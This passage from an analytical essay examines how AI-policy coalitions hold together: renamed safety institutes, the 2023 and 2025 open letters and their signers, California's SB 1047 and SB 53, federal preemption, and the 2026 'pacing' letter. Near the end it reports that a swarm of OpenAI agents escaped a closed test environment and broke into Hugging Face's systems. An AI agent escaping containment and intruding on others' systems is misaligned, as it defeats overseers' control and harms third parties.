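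The British institute therefore kept the subject closest to the original worry about superintelligence and dropped one of the main concerns of AI ethics. This is better evidence than a mission statement that "AI safety" has a narrow meaning in practice, because it shows what an institution kept when it had to choose. But this is only one institution, and ministers also had political reasons to avoid arguments about bias and free speech.

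The American institute had said its purpose was to help advance "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI" (quoted in Harding and Kirk-Giannini). In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with regulation that had held innovators back. The centre became the industry's main government contact for AI testing. It emphasised national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and the assessment of foreign systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed testing agreements with the old institute in 2024 and continued to work with the new centre.

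The international network dropped "safety" from its name six months after its American member did, and it kept all its members. The new name describes the work the members share but not its purpose. An official who fears losing control of AI and one who mainly wants to help companies sell it can use the same test, much as Star and Griesemer would expect. The change may also have made it easier for the United States to remain a member, although that was not part of the official explanation.

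The network's stable membership is no evidence that ethics researchers accepted these changes, because its members are government bodies.

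## Do signers of an open letter share its demand? AI statements of 2023 and 2025

The government bodies in the international network test AI systems together. People who sign an open letter may never do anything else together, so they are a coalition only in a loose sense. Campaigners and journalists still tend to treat a long list of names as evidence that the signers want the same thing. We can check this against three statements about AI, because their organisers asked for very different things and some signers have explained why they signed.

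### What the three texts ask for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of about 600 words, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to agree on shared safety rules. The letter also called for new regulators, watermarking and legal liability for harm.

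The letter did not explain how to tell, before a system was trained, whether it would be more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, suggested using the amount of computation in a training run but gave no figure. It also conceded that the wider measures would take longer than six months, and left open whether the pause should continue until they were ready.

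Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. Signers agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not ask for any law, pause or budget. The Verge reported that the drafters had trimmed the sentence to make it as broadly acceptable as possible. The Center wanted to make it common knowledge how many people worried about the most severe risks.

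The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence 2023 statement, as did the environmentalist Bill McKibben. Atoosa Kasirzadeh also signed, and later warned, with Gyevnár, against tying the name "AI safety" to existential risk. Her signature is consistent with that warning because the statement does not mention AI safety.

The Future of Life Institute released its second text, the 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

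| | Pause letter (March 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) | Superintelligence statement (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 600 words | 22 words | 30 words, plus a short preamble |
| Demand | A pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | That the world treat extinction from AI as a priority | A prohibition with two conditions for lifting it |
| Left open | How to measure power, and what follows the pause | What anyone should do | What counts as superintelligence, and who decides that the conditions are met |
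| Signatures | 31,810 | Hundreds | 134,015 |
| Entry | Anyone could add a name | Organisers verified each signer | Anyone could add a name |

### Why early signers put their names to the pause letter

Few people have asked signers what they meant by signing. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, did so for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They emailed the first hundred signers of the pause letter whose addresses were public, and nearly every early signer connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, and spoke to 21 signers in person.

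Almost none of these signers had much hope that the letter would lead to a six-month pause. Some liked the idea, but several thought it unrealistic or the wrong step. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signer had not read the whole letter. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing, although the letter he signed demanded that labs halt their largest training runs.

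These signers mainly wanted to get somebody's attention. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies cover for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators, since a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Joe Kwon, a researcher, said he would be happy if the letter drew public attention to the risks, even though the moratorium failed.

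The signers also had different worries. Several feared that AI would flood politics with misinformation, and most mentioned jobs to some degree. Vardi expected AI to improve phishing emails, Phillip Isola of MIT worried most about weapons, and Winfield was angry about the treatment of Kenyan workers who moderate violent content for Meta. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. James Koppel did fear it, and argued that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build it.

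All the signers consulted agreed that companies were developing AI too fast, and none would have left its development entirely to the free market. They disagreed about what to do instead. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wanted strong rules that applied to industry but not to research. Benjamin Rosman wanted to limit public access to the largest models. Vardi and Isola mentioned controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons, and Koppel thought nobody should build anything more powerful than GPT-4.

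These signers shared a general direction, which Sabatier would probably have placed in the policy core, and treated the six-month pause as a detail. That fits his theory fairly well. It fits the example of the nine organisations badly, because the letter was quite exact about what should stop and for how long, and some people signed even though its demand did not suit them. They could do so because a signature committed them to nothing. The House members who voted for a nuclear freeze and then for a new missile were in a similar position.

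The study has serious limits. It is a course paper without peer review, and about three-quarters of the people contacted did not contribute. Signers with reservations may have been especially keen to explain them. Most interviews took place a month or more after the letter appeared, when it had been widely criticized and no pause was in sight, which made it easier for signers to say they had never expected one. The Institute had also personally invited many of the early signers, so the tens of thousands who signed later may have taken the demand more literally.

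The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, accepted that not all signers agreed with it completely. It explained that its staff wrote the letter in consultation with a few experts and the heads of several organisations, and that the other signers learned of it only when asked to sign. It also admitted that pranksters had added false names before it improved its checks. The total number of signatures is uncertain too, since Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 within two months, far above the Institute's own figure.

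### From Steve Bannon to Susan Rice

The 2025 signers were politically much more varied. They included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, the Pope's adviser on AI, Prince Harry and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, published by the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement, called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

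The preamble helped make this possible by listing economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, national security and extinction, so people with quite different fears could find their own. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a later posting of the launch announcement, quotes some signers' reasons. Moore called superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and unnecessary. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that "groom our kids" and make money from ads. In *The perpetual technological cage*, another signer objected that everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits.

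Signers of the 2025 statement seem to disagree about what they demanded. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The statement resembles one of Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreements, except that his judges agree on who wins the case.

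The Institute promoted the statement with a poll in which 64% of American adults opposed developing superhuman AI before it is safe and controllable. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, that figure combines 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it with 34% who would allow it once somebody had confirmed it was safe. Both groups could sign the same statement today, but they would split once the conditions were met, because only the second would want to lift the ban.

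### Who decides that superintelligence is safe?

The statement doesn't specify who decides whether its conditions are met. "Broad scientific consensus" might mean a vote of AI researchers, a report by national academies or the absence of prominent dissent, and "public buy-in" might mean a poll, an election or a treaty. The organisers also defined superintelligence inconsistently. In the preamble, it outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but in the launch announcement it only has to do so on "most". An AI system that beat everyone at two-thirds of these tasks would meet only the second definition.

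Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, thought that any version definite enough to enforce would be much less attractive to sign. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2025) recounts the argument that followed. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can first establish that they share a goal and then work out plans. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, pointed out that campaigners rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice.

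Ball objects partly to the conditions themselves. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (Shapira), a transcript of their later debate, he argued that researchers cannot find out whether a superintelligent system is safe without building at least large parts of it, so a ban would need an exception for some approved group, which would then have a monopoly. He also expected a legal definition to cover useful systems, such as one that had largely solved mathematics and was better than any human at programming and legal reasoning.

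Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. Instead, a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, would make companies show independent experts that a system's harms were acceptably small. Ball observed that this was a licensing system rather than a ban. He also predicted that other interests would try to use the regulator, for instance by demanding proof that a model would not cause job losses. Ball's prediction seems plausible because the signers include people who worry about jobs. The signers might start to disagree as soon as somebody drafted the safety standards.

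*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a far stricter version of the prohibition. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 floating point operations, require approval for runs above 10^22 and restrict some research, potentially for decades. The 10^24 limit is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, an existing Chinese model, was trained with about four times the computation this limit would allow.

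Mowshowitz reads the statement in nearly the opposite way, as covering only work with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. He argues that if superintelligence is as far off as many of the statement's critics believe, any reasonable version would hardly affect AI development for the next few years. A company could accept this reading and carry on much as before, whereas Scher and colleagues' version would stop its largest training runs. A signature does not show which version the signer would accept.

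The conditions may have reduced goodwill towards the statement. Ball said he would have kept quiet if it had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence, which suggests that the conditions were his main objection. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised, because he had assumed that the organisers added the conditions to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have stayed silent.

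### What signers backed later

Nobody seems to have tracked whether the signers of these texts went on to support the same laws. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed both the extinction statement and the superintelligence statement. Barto, who wanted regulators to leave research alone, signed the pause letter and the extinction statement. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed another text asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

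The lists differ most clearly in which company leaders signed. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Leaders of their companies were absent from the 2025 list, according to *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*, a newsletter summary reposted by Stephen's Lighthouse. However, the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* counts researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signers.

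The vagueness view would predict this, since the leaders supported a sentence that required nothing of them but did not sign one that might have stopped their main project. But they may have had other reasons. They had no duty to sign every statement, and the political climate had changed. Transformer noted that a week before the launch, the White House's AI adviser had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". An executive could still have fully agreed with the 2023 sentence and declined to sign the 2025 statement because of its timing.

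Mowshowitz suggested asking the people who signed in 2023 to reaffirm the sentence. Those who refused would have changed their minds about the risk or about the downsides of mentioning it. Those who reaffirmed it but rejected the prohibition would disagree about the remedy.

His own record shows why signing one statement doesn't reliably indicate support for another. He declined to sign the pause letter, which he thought deeply flawed, but was happy to sign the extinction statement. He complains that critics have since used the pause letter against anyone who warns about advanced AI, as though all those people had wanted that pause.

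### Does a short text attract a broader group?

The shortest text has by far the fewest signatures, so the counts do not suggest that the two short statements drew broad support because they were short. Its lower count is probably due to how the organisers collected signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* explained that the Center had verified signers by email or personal contact. The other two texts were open to everyone, and the Institute's 2025 total also included at least 5,000 signatures gathered by the campaign group Ekō.

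The number of signatures also depends on time and publicity. The superintelligence statement had more than 700 signatures at its launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). It had almost 65,000 by the end of the month and has since passed 134,000. The wording stayed the same, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of the wording's effect.

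The variety of signers is a better measure of breadth, and the short texts do better on it. The extinction statement drew the heads of rival companies, and the superintelligence statement drew politicians and religious leaders who rarely sign anything together. But the texts differ in more than length. The extinction statement calls for no action, while the superintelligence statement calls for a prohibition. Different organisers, with different contacts, collected the signatures. The superintelligence statement also appeared in October 2025, two and a half years after the pause letter. By then people had more experience with chatbots, and the earlier statements had made it more respectable to worry about AI in public.

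The organisers also chose words to suit the people they wanted. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate attempt to collect signatures from AI safety researchers. One commenter recommended first asking the main signers what they would sign, and believed that the Center for AI Safety had done this. Another had privately circulated the 2025 statement before its release and thought the organisers had secured some major names before it reached him. If so, the wording and the breadth of the lists each partly explain the other.

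The same post provides evidence that short texts also put people off. Some researchers agreed that a ban on superintelligence would be desirable but declined to sign a brief statement supporting one. They objected that a term was ambiguous, that the text had no mechanism for lifting the ban, or that it left out their own main concern. Satisfying them would have been difficult, because the organisers would have had to check any change to the wording with everyone who had already signed. This makes open letters unusually hard to refine.

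A proper test would randomly assign different wordings within one population. For example, the same organiser could send each member of a large professional association one of four texts on the same day. Two would be short and two long, and one of each length would make an exact demand while the other left it open. This would separate the effect of length from that of precision. Members would have to agree to publish their names, since ticking a box in an anonymous survey commits them to even less than signing a letter.

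If 10% of people would sign one wording and 13% the other, the test would need roughly 1,800 people per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Researchers should also record each signer's politics, field and main worry, so that they can measure how varied the signers are as well as how many signed.

A few weeks later, the researchers would ask the signers what they thought they had demanded, then show them a specific measure, such as a licensing system or a cap on computation, again chosen at random. Signers could back the measure, stay on the list without backing it, or withdraw their names. Tomz and Van Houweling's experiment with candidates did not include this second stage. If people who had signed the open wording withdrew more often than those who had signed the exact wording, that would be good evidence that making the demand precise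 had led them to withdraw.

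## Do supporters change when a bill is rewritten? Frontier AI laws

People can sign an open letter without saying which law they would accept. It is harder to support a bill that vaguely, because legislators have to vote on particular wording. California's legislative committees publish lists of the organisations that wrote in for or against each bill. Each amendment refines the bill on a known date, so a researcher can compare the lists from before and after it.

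California state senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills to regulate frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024, and signed the second, the much narrower SB 53, in 2025.

### SB 1047 and the August amendments

SB 1047 applied to developers of the largest AI models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the June 2024 version covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. The 10^26 threshold is ten times the one at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and one of the bill's sponsors said no public model had yet reached it.

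Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The plan had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. The developer could not release a model that posed such a risk, and from 2028 would need a certificate from an outside auditor. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to check who their customers were. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would oversee the system. The attorney general could seek up to 10% of a model's development cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

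Wiener loosened much of this in August. Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in American negligence law. They limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They also removed the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury for false statements. But they added requirements that developers publish their safety plans and that auditors follow binding rules.

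Anthropic had said in July that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* lists its requests, which included removing the Frontier Model Division, the perjury language and the checks on computing customers. It got the first two but not the third. Anthropic (2024) then wrote to Newsom that the bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) counted the company as a supporter, which overstates the support in the letter.

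The amendments changed hardly anyone else's position. On the same day as Anthropic's letter, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener opposing the bill and asking for federal rules. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised "a single provision", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Meta called the bill "well intended but not ready to become law" (CalMatters (2024)). A group of Democrats in Congress credited Wiener with adding flexibility but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct" (House Science Committee Democrats (2024)). The California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade groups wrote in *FLOOR ALERT* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill.

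If OpenAI objected mainly to a state regulating frontier AI at all, Wiener could not have satisfied it by rewording the bill. Anthropic had stated its terms in advance, as the cautious organisations in the earlier example might, so he knew which concessions would help. Consumer Watchdog complained in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* that SB 1047 had been weakened somewhat after suggestions from Anthropic. The same amendment can thus make a bill more attractive to a company and less attractive to campaigners, although complaining is a milder response than withdrawing support.

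Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for a different reason. He thought that because it covered only the most expensive models, it could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones that might prove just as dangerous. He also disliked strict rules that applied regardless of where a system was used. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". So the companies that had opposed the bill got the veto they wanted, but a state law was still possible.

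### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. Its leaders were Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly argued against SB 1047. Their report came out in June 2025 and did not endorse any bill. It recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks, that they report serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also favoured independent evaluation and warned against using general measures of company size to decide which companies to regulate.

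The first version of SB 53 was a modest bill that protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The California Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition to it, and the state Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May. Wiener then drew on the report to add rules on transparency and incidents. Trade groups objected to these additions, creating opposition that the narrower bill had not faced.

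The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes the bill as amended again on 5 September. The bill applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties fall only on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. They must also publish their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

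Wiener had given up a great deal since SB 1047. SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's ban on releasing a dangerous model, its shutdown requirement and its checks on computing customers. The September amendments also removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. They ended whistleblower protection for contractors, including some of the people companies hire to test their models. SB 53 is stricter in one respect. It allows a fine for failing to publish a document or report an incident, whereas the final version of SB 1047 would have penalised a developer only after harm or an imminent threat.

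The new bill also changed who decides what safety requires. Under SB 1047, developers had to meet a common legal standard, and auditors would have checked whether they had. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets each developer decide what to write about them. Large developers must then follow what they wrote. This is close to Star and Griesemer's standardised form, which everyone fills in the same way for different purposes. Anthropic and a rival can both comply while disagreeing about which capabilities are dangerous. On Star and Griesemer's account of cooperation, SB 53 would therefore meet less resistance than SB 1047, even though both bills cover roughly the same models.

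### Who changed position

The positions below come from the committee lists and public letters. A dash means that no position appears in them. This is not evidence that a company was neutral, because a company can let a trade association speak for it.

| | SB 1047 before the August amendments | SB 1047 after them | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Would support if amended | Benefits probably outweighed costs | Supported |
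| OpenAI | – | Opposed | – |
| Meta | Called it hard to fix | Opposed | – |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |
| Business Software Alliance | Opposed unless amended | – | Opposed |
| Encode, a youth-led AI group | Sponsored | Sponsored | Sponsored |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Sponsored | Sponsored | – |
| SEIU California, a union | Supported | – | Supported |
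| California Federation of Labor Unions | – | – | Supported |
| Oakland Privacy | Would support if amended | – | Supported |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Would support if amended | – | – |
| Fei-Fei Li | Argued against it | – | – |

The full lists changed more than these rows suggest. Of the 39 organisations that supported SB 1047 in June 2024, only ten appear among the 54 that supported SB 53 in September 2025. None of the other 29 appears as an opponent, and many were start-ups, investment funds or student groups that may simply not have written a second letter. Still, it would be an exaggeration to say that one continuous coalition supported both bills.

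The newcomers were more varied. They included Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and other groups concerned with children, along with ironworkers and the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter. The University of California also supported SB 53 and stood to gain from it, since the bill would place CalCompute there if possible. Few of these organisations work mainly on catastrophic risk, yet SB 53 was narrower than SB 1047 and defined that risk tightly. Perhaps they cared more about getting a first state law on powerful AI than about its exact contents, or joined because allies asked them to.

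The number of organisations opposed fell from 21 to nine, counting those that would have dropped their opposition if Wiener made changes. All nine had also opposed SB 1047. Those that dropped out included associations for land title companies and traffic-barricade firms, which had less obvious reason to care about a law covering a few AI developers.

These lists may not show who supported the rewritten bill. The committee warned that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions after the September amendments. A safety group that wanted audits could have been listed as supporting the bill after audits were removed. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025), which verified positions on 9 September, did not list Anthropic, but the Assembly committee's analysis for 11 September did.

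### Did the report persuade the opponents?

Supporters and opponents of SB 53 both used the report in their arguments. The sponsors matched the bill's main duties to passages in the report, and Anthropic praised the principle of "trust but verify" that the bill took from it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations quoted the report against the bill. The report had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, and they pointed out that SB 53 used revenue to decide which companies had the heaviest duties.

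The Chamber softened its position from outright opposition to opposing the bill unless it was amended. The report probably contributed little to this change. In September the Chamber thanked Wiener for improvements made "over the last several weeks", but the report was about three months old by then. Several of those improvements also moved the bill further from the report. For example, the experts had stressed independent evaluation, and the amendments removed the audits. If the report had persuaded the Chamber, the Chamber's opposition should have eased as the bill moved closer to the report.

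The report may have mattered more to Newsom. He had asked for evidence and then received a bill presented as following his own experts. The legislature needed little persuading. Ghaffary (2024) reported an Assembly vote of 41 to 9 for SB 1047, and the Senate's analysis gives 45 to 7 for SB 53. The outcomes differed because Newsom vetoed the first bill and signed the second, so counting organisations may do little to explain why SB 53 became law.

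### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act uses much the same model as SB 53. The version legislators first passed in 2025 required large developers to write a safety framework and to report incidents within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days SB 53 allows. Its penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Sabatier would call these differences in deadlines and penalty amounts secondary.

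Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits, which California dropped. It is a harder test of support than SB 53 because an outsider has to judge whether a company has kept its promises. Anthropic's support for SB 53 cannot show whether it would accept audits, because that bill didn't require them. Its 2024 letter is slightly better evidence. When Anthropic judged that SB 1047's benefits likely outweighed its drawbacks, the bill still required outside audits, so an audit requirement was not enough on its own to turn the company against a bill. The trade groups have shown no comparable willingness. If a company stayed silent on SB 53 but supported annual audits in Illinois, that would be good evidence against the idea that companies simply support the weakest version of a bill.

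### Opposing a ban, then weighing a bargain

While states were legislating on AI, Republicans in Congress tried to stop them with a moratorium on state AI laws, which failed in 2025. House leaders were considering a new version by that November, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, by the Center for American Progress. President Trump demanded a single federal standard the same month. Overriding state laws with a federal one is called preemption.

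The alliance against the moratorium was very broad. Leicht's *The Flood* says it included committed Democrats and right-wing populists, as well as labour unions, child safety groups and AI safety organisations. Like the Californian fishers who jointly rejected protected areas, they only had to agree on what to stop, and could differ on what AI law should contain. A union could want to protect jobs and a parents' group could want limits on chatbots, and the moratorium threatened both goals.

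In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create federal rules on transparency and audits (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Leicht describes it as a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI, with stronger enforcement and more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In exchange, the act would suspend state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years (eWeek, *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*).

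Industry, labour and civil-society groups opposed the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). State leaders feared losing their power to regulate (Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026)). The White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies (Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026)). So the concession to industry put off campaigners without winning over all of industry.

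Prominent AI safety groups also rejected the draft, although it offered much of what they wanted. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht reports that the advertisements left out the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. He thinks the group and its allies expected a better deal later and had committed themselves to a coalition in which most members would never trade away state laws for narrow rules on frontier AI.

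If Leicht is right, the alliance held together in 2026 partly because of its purpose in 2025, which was to defend state laws. Members who had joined for that purpose could not easily offer those laws as concessions. This limited the safety groups' tactics even though nobody had rewritten the alliance's aim. Leicht liked the draft and thinks the safety movement relies too heavily on one strategy, so his account of the movement's motives may be unsympathetic.

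Another, simpler explanation is that a safety group could reject the draft on its merits, without considering its allies. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption clause was broad enough to make it harmful overall. He wanted Congress to fix it. SB 53 regulates how companies develop frontier models, so it appears to be the kind of law the clause would suspend.

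People concerned with safety were split at least three ways over the draft. Some wanted to accept its bargain, some to repair it and some to defeat it. They had not been divided like this over the moratorium, which offered nothing in return for the loss of state laws. Removing the preemption clause would help show why people opposed the draft. Safety groups could then support it without breaking with the unions, and anyone who had used preemption as a convenient reason to refuse would need another one.

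### Four reasons to change sides

The trade groups' softer position on SB 53 is best explained by the bill's narrower text. They said so themselves, and their letter came soon after the amendments. But in 2024, narrowing a bill did not change the Chamber's position. It had complained in June about possible criminal liability and harsh penalties, and Wiener's August amendments partly addressed both complaints. SB 53 went much further, replacing penalties tied to harm with modest fines tied to publishing and reporting. Opponents may soften only after a bill drops the duty that worries them most.

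There is less evidence that anyone's beliefs about AI changed. In the letters quoted in the committee's 2025 analysis, no one reports a new view of how dangerous the technology is. The Chamber's stated reasons did change. In 2024 it worried about the effect on start-ups, and in 2025 it complained that SB 53 overlooked small companies with dangerous models. It insisted that this was consistent with its earlier position, but a drafter would have to loosen the rules for small companies to meet the first complaint and tighten them to meet the second. An organisation's published objections are therefore an uncertain guide to what would satisfy it. Federal officials' beliefs seem to have changed more. Bullock describes a remarkable shift after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had a new ability to carry out cyberattacks, in April 2026.

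Anthropic's support for SB 53 is quite consistent with its commercial interests. The company wrote in a letter that the bill would formalise what it already did, and that without a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety work. The law would cost Anthropic little and would stop rivals from saving money by cutting back. But Anthropic named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft in the same letter as having adopted similar practices. The law would have cost them little too, yet none of them is on the list of supporters, so cost alone cannot explain why only Anthropic among the four supported the bill.

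Companies may also have accepted SB 53 because they feared something worse. Newsom had promised that California would act, and New York's legislature had just passed a bill with larger penalties. A trade group that fought every version risked having no influence on the one that became law. As one would expect, none of the letters give this as a reason, so the only evidence for it is the timing.

Fear could also have influenced campaigners. After Congress nearly took away the states' power to regulate AI, a weak state law may have looked much better than none. That would help explain why safety groups backed SB 53 even though it didn't require audits, while prominent ones rejected a 2026 federal draft that was stricter with developers. If they had judged each text by the duties it placed on AI companies, they should have preferred the federal one.

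## Does support survive a plan? The 2026 call to pace AI development

The idea of "pacing the frontier" became specific much faster than California's frontier AI legislation, which took about a year to get from the first bill to the second. In late July 2026, employees of AI companies asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible. By the end of November, Dario Amodei had turned their phrase into principles for a federal law, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Several people and companies responded at more than one stage, which gives a rough idea of how much support remained after each addition.

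### A letter about being able to slow down

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that deliberate pacing would require, but they did not call for a slowdown. They argued that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that competition made every company and country reluctant to slow down alone. They wrote of "emerging risks" and did not mention extinction.

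The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signers and attributed much of that support to the letter's wording. The drafters had separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, so people could sign even if they thought it too early to act. They used the word "pacing", whereas earlier campaigners had demanded a pause or a shutdown. They also did not state the full extent of the danger, so signers did not have to endorse any particular view of it. Mowshowitz thought the drafters had said about as much as they could without losing signers.

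His explanation only partly supports the view that vagueness attracts members. The employees' letter was vague about the danger and about how much slowing "pacing" might involve, but its request was fairly definite and it openly postponed the divisive decision. Dean Ball's signature suggests that the postponement mattered. Ball had criticised the 2025 statement on superintelligence because he thought its conditions were unworkable. By July 2026 he worked at OpenAI, and he signed the letter, explaining that he did not know whether slowing AI development would ever be necessary but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for it.

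OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared the list of signers with employee numbers on LinkedIn and found that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its subsidiary DeepMind. Anthropic has about a fifth of these companies' combined staff but supplied half of their signers. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so the low percentages do not show that everyone else disagreed. The only major company Mowshowitz found conspicuously missing was Elon Musk's xAI.

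A company gives up very little by promising to prepare. Marcus had made this complaint in June in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, when Anthropic first wrote of wanting the "option" to slow down. He thought the company would never use the option and called the talk of it "cost-free". The employees' letter was open to the same suspicion until somebody actually proposed slowing down.

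### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, less than seven weeks after the letter, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He had changed his mind, but Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reports that he still considered the 2023 pause letter premature because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents.

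Two developments had persuaded Amodei. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that more capable agents with the same faults could do far more damage within six to twelve months.

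The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out what he proposed:

- Embedded evaluators: every frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they could check whether it followed its own safety practices and report incidents.
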